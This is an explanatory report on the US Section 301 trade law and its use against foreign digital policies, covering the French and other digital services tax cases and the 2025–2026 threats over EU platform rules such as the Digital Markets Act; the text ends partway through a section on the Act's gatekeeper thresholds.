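# Section 301 trade retaliation against foreign digital and AI regulation

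## How Section 301 works, and how EU rules spread abroad

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate another country's laws and practices and respond with tariffs on its goods or restrictions on its services. Since 2025, US officials have threatened to use it against the European Union's laws on online platforms, which they consider unfair to American technology companies. The threat also applies to several other governments that have passed or drafted laws modeled on the EU's.

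The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) runs the process. Congress first gave the power to the President and moved it to USTR in 1988, although the President may still direct USTR's actions in a particular case. Congress widened the law's definition of "commerce" in 1984. The current definition, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), covers services that transfer information and trade-related direct investment abroad by US persons. A European rule on search engines or app stores can therefore burden US commerce even if no American product crosses a border.

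### A case from petition to expiry

Any interested person, such as a company or a trade association, may petition USTR for an investigation. USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to open one, and it must publish its reasons if it declines. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative after consulting its advisory committees. It did so for China in August 2017, four days after a presidential memorandum raised the subject, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *HMTX Industries LLC v. US* (2025).

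On the day an investigation opens, USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations. It may delay this request for up to 90 days to strengthen the petition, which also delays the later deadlines. If the complaint involves a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must use that agreement's dispute procedure, after 150 days at the latest. A complaint that involves no agreement skips this step, which gives USTR a reason to frame its cases so that they don't involve one.

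Officials from several agencies, sitting as the Section 301 Committee, collect written comments and hold hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), the committee's recommendations go through a second interagency body before reaching USTR. USTR must give interested persons at least 30 days' notice to present their views, and must hold a public hearing if one of them asks for it. It can postpone both until after its decision if it judges that the case requires quick action.

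USTR then determines whether the practice meets the legal tests and, if so, what to do about it. It usually has 12 months from the start of the investigation. If a trade agreement is involved, it has 18 months or until 30 days after the dispute procedure ends, whichever comes first. Before any tariff takes effect, USTR normally proposes an action, typically a list of products and a rate. Semmel, Braverman and Sprenkel (2026), in *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Into Excess Supply, Forced Labor Prohibitions*, describe a second round of public comment at this stage, followed by the final action.

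USTR must start the final action within 30 days of the determination. It may delay the action by up to 180 days if the petitioner or most representatives of the affected US industry ask it to, or if it concludes that talks are progressing or that a delay would help produce a solution. During the delay, USTR can lawfully use a tariff it has announced but not yet applied as leverage in talks.

A case that starts with a petition and ends with the full delay can take more than a year and a half, but cases can also move much faster. In March 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs, USTR opened an investigation of 60 economies over their failure to keep out goods made with forced labor. It finished the investigation in June and imposed tariffs in July.

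USTR can later modify or end an action if the burden on US commerce has grown or shrunk, if one of several statutory grounds for dropping a mandatory action applies, or, in discretionary cases, if the action is "no longer appropriate". It must first consult the domestic industry and take comments. An action expires after four years unless the petitioner or any representative of the industry that benefits from it asks in the last 60 days for it to continue. After such a request, USTR must review how well the action has worked and how it has affected the US economy, including consumers.

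### The legal tests

A foreign practice can meet the tests in three ways besides directly breaching a trade agreement, and the choice among them determines how much freedom USTR has.

A practice is "unjustifiable" if it violates, or is inconsistent with, the international legal rights of the United States. Examples include a denial of national treatment (treating foreign companies no worse than domestic ones) or of most-favored-nation treatment (treating one foreign country no worse than any other). USTR must act if it finds that a practice breaks a trade agreement, or that it is unjustifiable and burdens or restricts US commerce. However, USTR need not act if a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling has gone against the US position, if the other government agrees to end the practice or pay compensation, or if acting would seriously harm national security. In extraordinary cases, it may also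 decline to act because retaliation would hurt the US economy out of proportion to the benefit.

"Unreasonable" is the broadest term. It covers a practice that is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", whether or not it violates any US legal right. Congress's examples include denying fair opportunities to set up a business, tolerating anticompetitive conduct that shuts out US goods or services, and permitting forced labor. They also include inadequate protection of intellectual property, even where the country complies with the WTO agreement on intellectual property. In 2016, Congress added persistent failure to enforce commitments to the United States, including those on digital trade and cross-border data flows. USTR must also consider, where appropriate, the opportunities that foreign companies have in the United States.

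"Discriminatory" practices include, where appropriate, those that deny national or most-favored-nation treatment to US goods, services or investment. This overlaps with the first test, but USTR can find discrimination without showing that a treaty entitled the United States to equal treatment.

For both unreasonable and discriminatory practices, USTR must again find a burden on US commerce, and it must also decide that US action is appropriate. Complaints about platform regulation fit most naturally under this discretionary branch of the law. Trade agreements cover only the subjects governments have agreed on, so a law that sets competition duties for large platforms may fall outside all of them. Congress wrote the "unreasonable" category so that USTR could act despite such gaps.

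The burden itself is not hard to show. Section 301 does not require evidence of "substantial", "serious" or "material" injury, as other US trade laws do, according to the Congressional Research Service, cited in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that wants the United States to be ready to retaliate, adds that petitioners still need to show some credible harm.

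A mandatory action must match the value of the burden that the foreign practice imposes, but a discretionary action has no such limit. Oddly, this allows a larger response under the discretionary finding, even though that finding requires less proof of legal wrongdoing.

### The remedies

Once USTR has made its findings, it can:

- impose tariffs or other import restrictions on the country's goods, with a preference for tariffs;
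- impose fees or restrictions on the country's services;
- restrict or refuse the federal licenses and permits that foreign service suppliers need to enter the US market;
- suspend or withdraw trade agreement concessions;
- withdraw duty-free treatment under certain preference programs, if the practice also breaks the conditions of those programs;
- sign a binding agreement in which the other country ends the practice, removes the burden or compensates the United States.

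USTR's power over services matters in a technology dispute because European companies also sell services in the United States. But USTR can act only on licenses that an agency grants, or applications still pending, on or after the date of the petition or of USTR's own decision to investigate. It must also consult the regulator of any regulated service before adding fees or restrictions.

USTR may retaliate against any goods or any part of the economy, not only the sector that caused the complaint. For example, it planned tariffs on French handbags and cosmetics in response to France's tax on digital revenue. Such tariffs hurt exporters who had nothing to do with the policy, giving them a reason to lobby their own government against it.

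After a settlement, USTR must monitor whether the other country has kept its promises. If USTR concludes that it has not, the failure is legal grounds for mandatory action. A government that settles a complaint about an "unreasonable" law therefore takes on a commitment it did not have before.

### The record before 2019

In the 1980s the United States used Section 301 to open foreign markets, and economists disagreed sharply about whether it should. Jagdish Bhagwati called the approach "aggressive unilateralism", which became the title of a 1990 book he edited with Hugh Patrick. Critics objected that the United States alone decided what counted as unfair, then demanded concessions under threat and offered none in return. Defenders replied that the trade rules of the time were too weak and too narrow to deal with the barriers American companies faced.

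Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott assessed 72 Section 301 cases in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994) and judged that US negotiators had at least partly achieved their aims in about half. That is a respectable success rate for threats, but "at least partly" is a generous standard, and a signed promise does not always produce more trade. All of the cases also predate the WTO, which opened in 1995 with a binding procedure for settling disputes.

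WTO members agreed to use that procedure rather than judge each other's breaches themselves. The European Communities argued that Section 301 was incompatible with this agreement because its deadlines allowed USTR to rule against another member before WTO proceedings had finished. In a December 1999 report, which WTO members adopted in January 2000, a panel agreed that the statute's wording posed a serious problem. It cleared the law anyway because the US government had committed to base any finding that another member had broken WTO rules on the outcome of WTO proceedings. The panel warned that the clearance would no longer hold if the United States abandoned that commitment.

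The United States made relatively little use of Section 301 over the next two decades. Between 1995 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, it used the law mainly to prepare cases for the WTO.

The first Trump administration changed that with the China investigation of 2017. After seven months, USTR found that China forced or induced American companies to hand over technology, among other practices. In 2018 USTR put 25% tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese imports, and China retaliated with tariffs on the same value of US exports. USTR then used its power to modify the action and added another $200 billion of goods, at 10% and later 25%. In 2019 it added a list worth about $120 billion. The Phase One deal of January 2020 lowered the rate on that last list to 7.5%.

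The result is hard to call a clear success in Bayard and Elliott's sense. China signed the Phase One deal, which covered some of the disputed practices, but the tariffs stayed. The Biden administration raised some of them in 2024, and in October 2025 USTR opened a new investigation into whether China had carried out the deal.

A WTO panel ruled against the China tariffs in September 2020. It found that they broke the most-favored-nation rule and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had agreed to, and it rejected the US defense that they protected public morals. The 1999–2000 undertaking was of little use here. A tariff above the agreed maximum falls under WTO rules even if it responds to an "unreasonable" practice that those rules don't cover. The ruling had no practical effect because the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear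 appeals. The case has been pending there since.

### What US courts have allowed

American importers, who pay the tariffs, also failed in US courts. The flooring company HMTX Industries and three other importers sued in September 2020, and more than 3,600 similar cases followed. They did not contest the original tariffs, on $50 billion of imports, but argued that a power to "modify" that action did not permit one at least seven times as large.

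The Court of International Trade upheld the added tariffs after first ordering USTR to explain how it had weighed thousands of public comments. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed in September 2025. It held that "modify" covers increases as well as reductions and sets no limit on their size, and that Congress required proportionality only for mandatory actions, not discretionary ones. The importers conceded at the hearing that USTR could have chosen a $300 billion action from the start. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of China Section 301 Tariff Challenge* (2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in force but does not endorse it.

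The ruling left two limits in place. First, USTR is an agency and must answer significant comments. The judges rejected the government's claim that the tariffs were the President's own decisions and so beyond ordinary review. Second, any tariff increase must still aim to end the practice that USTR investigated.

How thorough the investigation must be is now in dispute. On August 3, 2026, twenty-five states sued over the forced-labor tariffs, according to International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)*. Two small importers, one of spices and one of watches, were due to argue at the end of September that the government had not properly established its case against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). Small businesses have also told the court that USTR's report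 does not meet the statute's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*. A case against EU platform law would need the same kind of report, so the standard the judges set here would apply to it too.

### The Brussels effect, and where retaliation acts on it

The "Brussels effect" is the process by which EU rules come to govern conduct outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. The effect is de facto when companies apply the EU standard worldwide because that suits them, and de jure when other states write similar rules into their own law.

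Bradford set out several conditions for the de facto kind. The market must be large enough that companies will not give it up. The regulator needs the capacity to write and enforce complex rules, with heavy penalties, and the political will to set strict standards, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. A company that wants European consumers has to deal with them in Europe, whereas a bank can shift capital to another country.

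The last condition is that the company cannot easily split its conduct between markets. The obstacle may be technical, as when a company cannot separate European data from the rest, or legal, or financial, because one product line is cheaper than two. Where a company can turn a feature on only for European users, the rule tends to stay in Europe. This condition will matter for the EU's AI Act, because some of its duties concern how a company builds a model and others concern only how it sells one.

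Section 301 affects some of these conditions much more than others. Tariffs on European cars or wine can reduce the EU's political will by making it more costly to keep a strict rule or enforce it hard. If the EU then weakens the rule, the standard that companies carry abroad is weaker too. But tariffs have almost no effect on the number of consumers in the EU, their inability to move, or the cost of running two versions of a product. While the rule stands, an American company therefore has the same reasons as before to apply one standard everywhere, and none of the remedies lets USTR tell it how to design its products.

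Retaliation affects the de jure spread of EU rules more directly, because a government considering copying an EU law can weigh the benefits against the tariffs it might face before it passes anything. A smaller economy that sells much of its output to the United States is more vulnerable to those tariffs than the EU is.

The number of such governments is growing. The main model is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets competition duties in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. ITIF says the DMA inspired the United Kingdom's 2024 digital markets law and Japan's law on mobile software, as well as proposals or recommendations in South Korea, Australia and Brazil. It also concedes that the number of jurisdictions with competition laws has risen from about 30 to more than 130 since the late 1980s, and that most of the newcomers chose the European model although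 they understood the American one. This weakens the case for relying on threats, because a tariff has to outweigh the reasons these governments had for their choice.

The laws and proposals modeled on the DMA also differ from it in ways that affect a Section 301 case. British regulators write rules for each company and accept justifications that the DMA excludes. Japan's law covers only mobile software. Some of the other proposals have lower revenue thresholds and could cover domestic companies as well as large American ones. That would make discrimination harder to prove, though USTR could still call such a law unreasonable.

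## Digital services taxes: the first cases, from 2019, and their results

The first foreign digital policies that the United States challenged under Section 301 were digital services taxes (DSTs). A DST taxes a large company's revenue, not its profit, from digital services such as online advertising or marketplaces. Supporters want it to reach companies that earn a lot from a country's users but pay little income tax there. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment, such as an office, on its territory.

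The European Commission proposed an EU-wide DST in March 2018. EU tax laws need every member state's agreement, and Ireland, Sweden and Denmark were among those opposed. France then adapted the proposal into a national tax, which President Emmanuel Macron signed on July 24, 2019. USTR had opened its investigation two weeks earlier.

### The French tax

France's digital services tax takes 3% of gross revenue from targeted advertising and from "digital interfaces" that connect users, such as online marketplaces and dating sites. According to USTR's *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019), a group of companies pays only if it earns more than €750 million a year from these services worldwide and more than €25 million in France.

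To calculate their taxable French revenue, companies multiply their worldwide revenue from the service by the share of transactions, or of advertising views, that involve a user in France. The result can differ from what they actually earn there. If a marketplace earns $100 million in fees from 10 million transactions, and 750,000 of these involve a user in France, the French share is 7.5%, so the company pays 3% of $7.5 million, or $225,000. But if the French transactions bring in only $8 each, its actual French revenue is $6 million, and 3% of that would be $180,000. If they bring in more than the $10 average, the company pays less than 3% of its actual French revenue.

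A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower profit margins. A 3% tax takes 10% of a company's profit if it makes 30 cents of profit on each euro of revenue, and 60% if it makes 5 cents. A company that loses money still has to pay.

### The evidence for discrimination

USTR expected 27 groups to pay the tax, 17 of them American. In targeted advertising, eight of the nine groups were American and one was French. Among digital interfaces, 12 of the 21 were American and none was French.

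These numbers alone are weak evidence of discrimination. American companies lead both markets, so almost any tax on large advertising platforms would fall mainly on them, and ten of the 27 groups came from other countries, including China, Japan and Germany. USTR needed to show that France had set the scope of the tax to spare its own companies.

USTR's best evidence was a change that France made to the EU proposal. The Commission had applied the €750 million threshold to a company's total revenue, but France applied it only to revenue from the taxed services. The supermarket group Carrefour had revenue of about €78 billion in 2018 and ran online marketplaces, but it owed nothing because the marketplaces were too small a part of its business. Publicis, an advertising group with revenue of nearly €10 billion, probably escaped the tax for the same reason. Their American rivals started as internet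 companies and earned most of their money from the taxed services. France could have argued that a digital tax should apply to companies whose main business is digital, but USTR found no public explanation for the change.

France also exempted retailers that sell their own stock online, as French e-commerce companies tend to do, and services that mainly supply digital content, such as the French music service Deezer.

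USTR also quoted many French statements about the tax. Finance Minister Bruno Le Maire and other officials called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and a government website illustrated it with the four companies' logos. The name and logos show that France wanted to tax the largest companies, which it never hid. The more damaging remarks came from a member of the National Assembly, who said the tax would give French start-ups a comparative advantage, and an aide to Le Maire, who welcomed the chance that Amazon would pass on the cost and become less competitive.

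USTR also called the tax unreasonable because it was retroactive to January 2019, taxed revenue instead of income, applied to companies with no permanent establishment in France and singled out a small group. All ten witnesses at the hearing, including Google, Amazon and Facebook, supported the investigation.

Le Maire replied that the tax aimed at "fiscal justice" and also applied to Chinese and European companies, according to Xinhua's *US sanction threat for France's digital tax "unacceptable"* (2019). He had promised to withdraw it once governments agreed on a global rule, but parliament did not write that promise into the law. French officials also argued that digital companies paid tax rates 14 percentage points lower than other businesses. USTR answered that this figure came from a Commission analysis based on a company's research. According to USTR, that company said its research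 did not support the figure.

### How USTR sized the duties

In December 2019, USTR proposed duties of up to 100% on French goods worth $2.4 billion a year, including champagne, cheese and handbags. It was also considering fees or restrictions on French services (White & Case, *USTR Proposes Tariffs on French Goods and Possible Restrictions on Services*). Le Maire said the EU would be ready to retaliate (Reuters, *France and EU ready to fight back over US tariff threat*, 2019).

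Macron and President Donald Trump reached a truce in January 2020. France would delay collecting the tax until the end of the year and the United States would delay tariffs, a French official said in the BBC's *France agrees to delay new tax on tech giants*. This gave countries time to negotiate a global rule at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The United States then withdrew from those talks, according to EY's *USTR formalizes duty actions regarding France's Digital Services Tax* (2020).

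On July 10, 2020, the day of its 12-month deadline, USTR decided to impose a 25% duty on French goods worth about $1.3 billion a year. The list included cosmetics and handbags but not wine or cheese (Mayer Brown, 2020). USTR immediately delayed the duty for the maximum 180 days, until January 6, 2021.

The reduced duty roughly matched the tax. USTR (2020) estimated that the tax covered about $15 billion of American companies' revenue in 2020:

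- French tax on American companies: 3% of $15 billion = $450 million
- US duty on French goods: 25% of $1.3 billion = $325 million, if trade does not fall

The duty would therefore have raised about 72% as much as the tax. USTR described the two amounts as comparable, with the duty somewhat lower. It expected the tax to exceed $500 million for 2021, which would have brought the ratio below 65%. To match $450 million in tax revenue at the same duty rate, the duty would have had to cover $1.8 billion of goods.

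Both amounts could be lower in practice. Companies could deduct the DST from their taxable profits in France, which would return up to a third of it at the 33.3% tax rate. If every American company could do so in full, the tax would cost them only $300 million, slightly less than the duty. USTR argued that many of them paid too little French income tax to benefit. The 25% duty would discourage some imports, and if imports fell by a fifth, it would raise $260 million.

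USTR explained that it had considered the value of the transactions France taxed and the amount France charged American companies. The law did not require the duty to match the tax, because this was a discretionary case. USTR probably chose a duty of about the same size because it looks like compensation, is easier to defend, and leaves room for an increase later. The December proposal of a 100% duty on $2.4 billion of imports would have come to more than five times the tax if imports had stayed the same, although a duty that high would stop much of the trade.

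Even if the duty had exactly matched the DST, it would not have compensated the American platforms that pay the tax to France. American importers would have paid the duty, and the money would have gone to the US Treasury.

France began collecting its tax again in December 2020. On January 6, 2021, the day the duty was due to start, USTR suspended it indefinitely, and nobody ever paid it. USTR's *Notice of Modification of Section 301 Action* (2021) explained that the agency had ten similar investigations open and had not yet decided what to do about any of them.

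### Ten more investigations

USTR had opened those cases in June 2020, and its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes* (2020) described the status of each tax at the time. The table adds the outcomes.

| Jurisdiction | Tax or proposal in June 2020 | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% on online advertising, in force | Duties announced and suspended |
| India | 2% on online sales by foreign companies, in force | Duties announced and suspended |
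| Italy | 3%, in force | Duties announced and suspended |
| Turkey | 7.5%, in force | Duties announced and suspended |
| Spain | 3%, draft law | Duties announced and suspended |
| United Kingdom | 2%, bill almost through Parliament | Duties announced and suspended |
| Brazil | Proposal | Case dropped |
| Czech Republic | 7%, draft law | Case dropped |
| European Union | New proposal, based on the 3% plan of 2018 | Case dropped |
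| Indonesia | Adopted but not yet in effect | Case dropped |

India's tax was the easiest to call discriminatory because it applied only to foreign companies. The European taxes applied to domestic companies too, so USTR again had to argue that the choice of services and the thresholds made them discriminatory.

Spain and the United Kingdom both passed their taxes within months of USTR opening its cases. The investigations did not deter either of them.

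In March 2021, under President Joe Biden, USTR dropped the four cases in which no tax had taken effect. In June it announced 25% duties on just over $2 billion of goods from the other six countries. The duties would have raised about $500 million a year if trade stayed level, but USTR immediately suspended them for 180 days to give the OECD talks time to finish.

### The Pillar One settlements

The talks produced an agreement among 136 countries in October 2021. One part of it, Pillar One, would have let countries tax the largest multinationals on profits connected to customers there, even if the companies had no office in the country. It covered companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and profits above 10% of revenue. Those countries could together tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%. For example, a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit has €20 billion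 above the 10% threshold, so €5 billion would become taxable in its customers' countries. In return, governments would abolish their DSTs.

Pillar One still needed a treaty, so the United States reached interim agreements with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom on October 21, 2021, and with Turkey and India in November. The seven countries could keep collecting their DSTs until Pillar One took effect. If a company paid more during this period than it would have owed under Pillar One, it could subtract the difference from its later Pillar One tax. The United States ended all seven tariff actions, and USTR published the last termination notice on November 26.

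Both sides gave up very little. The United States canceled duties it had never collected. The other governments kept their revenue and promised to repeal their taxes only if Pillar One took effect. The US Senate could prevent that, because the Pillar One treaty required ratification by the home countries of most of the companies it covered.

The OECD published a draft treaty in October 2023, but no government had signed it when the settlements, which had been extended once, expired on June 30, 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD agreement had no force in the United States. The promised credits could not be used because there was no Pillar One tax to set them against.

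### Taxes repealed

In August 2024, India ended the 2% tax that USTR had investigated. The US had dropped its duties almost three years earlier, and the Indian government cited complaints that the tax was unclear and hard to comply with. In April 2025, India abolished an older 6% tax on online advertising, which the US case had not covered. It was then seeking a trade deal and trying to avoid the broad tariffs that Trump announced that week. The second repeal looks like a response to the threat of those tariffs, and Section 301 had little to do with either repeal.

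US pressure succeeded most clearly with Canada, which passed a 3% DST in June 2024. The tax covered revenue back to 2022, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, Trump broke off trade talks and promised new tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a Section 301 investigation was likely. On June 29, Canada announced it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

USTR never had to open a case against Canada. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and it wanted relief from existing tariffs. The possible investigation may have added to the pressure, but the immediate threat was the end of the talks. France had much less to lose in 2020, when the duty covered $1.3 billion of its goods.

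### Taxes kept

Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom all kept their taxes after the settlements lapsed. These are the six surviving taxes that USTR formally condemned, so Section 301 has a poor record on its main aim of getting them removed. It did delay France's collection, but by less than a year. It may also have made governments keener to reach the OECD agreement, but they had other reasons to want one. The Biden administration had rejoined the talks with its own proposal and wanted a global minimum tax, which was the other part of the agreement.

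Trump returned to the French tax in June 2026, just before a Group of Seven summit in France, threatening a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped the tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes* (2026). French wine already faced a 15% tariff under the 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States. Macron refused, saying that the deal had just settled tariffs and that the two sides needed stability. USTR had left wine off its 2020 list, and the tariff Trump now threatened was four times the rate on that list, with no attempt to match the tax.

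Claims in some 2026 legal commentary that the DSTs were already under new Section 301 investigation remain unconfirmed. Among USTR's major cases that year, the investigation of 60 economies concerned forced labor, and the 14 determinations that USTR (2026) announced in November concerned excess manufacturing capacity. In July, Trump said that the United States would investigate the EU, but CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported that his complaint was about fines on technology companies. The confusion may come from a White House memorandum of February 2025, which told USTR only to consider renewing the old tax cases.

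### Taxes never adopted

Of the four cases that USTR dropped, three concerned taxes that were only proposals. The EU's first plan failed because its members disagreed, before USTR had opened any DST case. The Commission shelved its second plan in July 2021 to help the OECD talks, four months after USTR had closed the EU case. American diplomacy deserves some credit for that decision, but little of it belongs to Section 301. The Czech and Brazilian proposals had domestic opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the American threat added.

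Trump has since threatened tariffs over DSTs that countries have not yet enacted. On June 26, 2026, he wrote that any country imposing a DST would "immediately" face a 100% tariff on all its goods, and that the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). He made a similar threat in August 2025 that also covered digital regulation.

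Trump could not impose such a tariff immediately, because Section 301 requires USTR to complete an investigation first and the Supreme Court had struck down his emergency tariffs. But even a later tariff may deter a government that has no digital services tax revenue to protect.

The threats had not ended interest in DSTs. Roughly half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or introduced one by June 2026, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group cited in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

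## Threats and investigations over EU platform law, 2025–2026

The EU laws that the United States began to attack in 2025 change how platforms work, whereas digital services taxes take a small percentage of their revenue. For example, the DMA requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products connect with theirs and forbids them from ranking their own services above those of rivals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules on illegal content, transparency and wider risks from platforms. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover under the DMA, or 20% for repeat offenses, and up to 6% under the DSA.

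### Threats in 2025

President Trump's memorandum of February 21, 2025 made foreign regulation a target of US tariffs and also raised the old tax cases. In the passage ITIF quotes, Trump promised tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes that were discriminatory, disproportionate, or a way of moving money or intellectual property from American companies to foreign governments and the local companies they favor. A fine therefore does not have to be discriminatory to justify a tariff under this policy. A White House fact sheet named the DMA and the DSA as laws the administration would examine, but USTR did not open a case.

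In April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines. It fined Apple €500 million for limiting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and consenting to the use of their data.

The two sides were then negotiating over Trump's broader tariffs. In July, Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached the Turnberry Agreement, which capped most US tariffs on EU goods at 15%. In a joint statement in August, both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not make platforms pay telecom companies for network use. The statement did not mention the DMA or the DSA. The Commission considers both laws justified, so it could sign without promising to change them. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in December that the deal contained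 language about "no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

Days after the joint statement, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He did not name the EU. Euronews (2025) reported that officials in Brussels had treated his earlier threats as bargaining tactics. This one came after the negotiations were supposed to be over. In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law over its advertising technology. Trump then threatened a Section 301 case to nullify the fine.

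Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in November that the United States could ease its steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, called this blackmail. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA.

On December 16, USTR threatened European service companies on social media, naming the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP, the advertising group Publicis and the French AI developer Mistral AI, among others. It wrote that the EU and some of its members had persisted in "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives", and that US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services in response. USTR was also preparing a Section 301 investigation, according to a person quoted in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms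 over digital tax*.

USTR had already used its power over services that year, when it charged Chinese ships port fees that it later suspended. A fee on an AI company would be harder to design. Customs officers can collect a duty on wine at the border, but Mistral's models reach American customers over the internet, and some are free to download. The threat may still have been useful, because it gave large European companies a reason to lobby against the DMA.

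### The turn to Section 301 in 2026

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, which he could impose within days of announcing them. He replaced them with a 10% tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. This gave USTR until July 24 to complete Section 301 investigations that could support longer-lasting tariffs.

USTR opened two sets of investigations in March, and both included the EU. One was the forced-labor investigation of 60 economies. The other concerned excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, and USTR said it would look for signs such as large trade surpluses and unused factories (Federal Register, 2026). The Commission rejected the accusation of overcapacity (Corlin, *Commission denies unfair trade practices as US opens new probe*, 2026) and promised to respond "firmly and proportionately" to any breach of the trade deal (Xinhua,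 *EU says will 'respond firmly' to any breach of EU-US trade agreement*, 2026).

Neither investigation concerned digital rules. ITIF, which wanted a case against the DMA, argued that USTR should build that case on ample evidence and keep it separate from the effort to replace lost tariffs. USTR's general counsel, Jennifer Thornton, said the goal of the March investigations was leverage, not revenue. But the July deadline came from a tariff's expiry, which made her claim harder to believe.

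The United States and the EU were also discussing the DMA, "really for the first time ever", Greer said in April. The United States hoped to change the law or its enforcement, but Ribera ruled out softening the rules and said the DMA was not a "bargaining chip". In early May, USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* page still listed no cases on EU digital rules.

### The Google fine and the announced investigation

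On July 21, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to open trade investigations. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that €460 million was for favoring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how businesses on Google Play, its app store, could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (PPC Land, 2026).

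These fines were far below the legal maximum. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the search fine at 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That implies a turnover of about €354 billion, so the Commission could have fined Google about €35 billion for the search breach alone. Fear of retaliation may have kept the amount down, but there are no DMA fines from before Trump's February 2025 memorandum to compare it with. The search decision covered nine Google services but not AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results.

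On the day of the fine, Greer said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that real dialogue over the DMA "can only take place during a ceasefire". He also called two other recent DMA decisions, on Android and search data, "de facto forced technology transfer" and said they carried "unreasonable financial penalties". Both phrases would suit a Section 301 case, because "unreasonable" is one of the statute's legal tests and forced technology transfer was the main charge in the 2017 China investigation.

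On July 24, Trump wrote that his social media post should serve as notice of an immediate trade investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted a substantial tariff and said that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Section 301 gives him no power to reverse them. The Commission could withdraw its decision, or an EU court could annul it, but USTR can only make it costly for the EU to keep the fine.

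A post is also not enough to open a case, because USTR must do so formally. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the investigation as if it had begun, but USTR does not appear to have opened one by early December, when no Federal Register notice, docket or hearing had come to light. If USTR opened one that month, it would normally have until December 2027 to decide.

Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* suggested that Trump could act faster by reviving the old investigation of digital services taxes. A tariff imposed that way to punish DMA fines would be open to challenge, because the Federal Circuit's ruling on the China tariffs requires a modified action to keep targeting the practice that USTR originally investigated. USTR dropped its case against the EU as a whole in 2021, and the taxes it condemned in Austria, France, Italy and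 Spain are unrelated to Google's search results.

Two other US tariffs on EU goods are separate from this dispute, though easily confused with it, because neither required USTR to find fault with EU platform law. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) reported that the forced-labor tariffs took effect on July 24, the day of Trump's post, at rates of 10% to 12.5%. In November, USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods over excess manufacturing capacity, with comments due by January 5, 2027, according to *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (Financial News, 2026).

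Trump's threat had not freed Google from the search decision, and the company began to comply. By September 8, two weeks before its deadline, it had changed its search results, but only in Europe, and warned that the changes made them worse. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures behind that warning came from Google. Google later appealed a separate order to share search data (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

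### Whether the DMA discriminates

To become a gatekeeper, a company must have earned at least €7.5 billion a year in the EU for three years running or had a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

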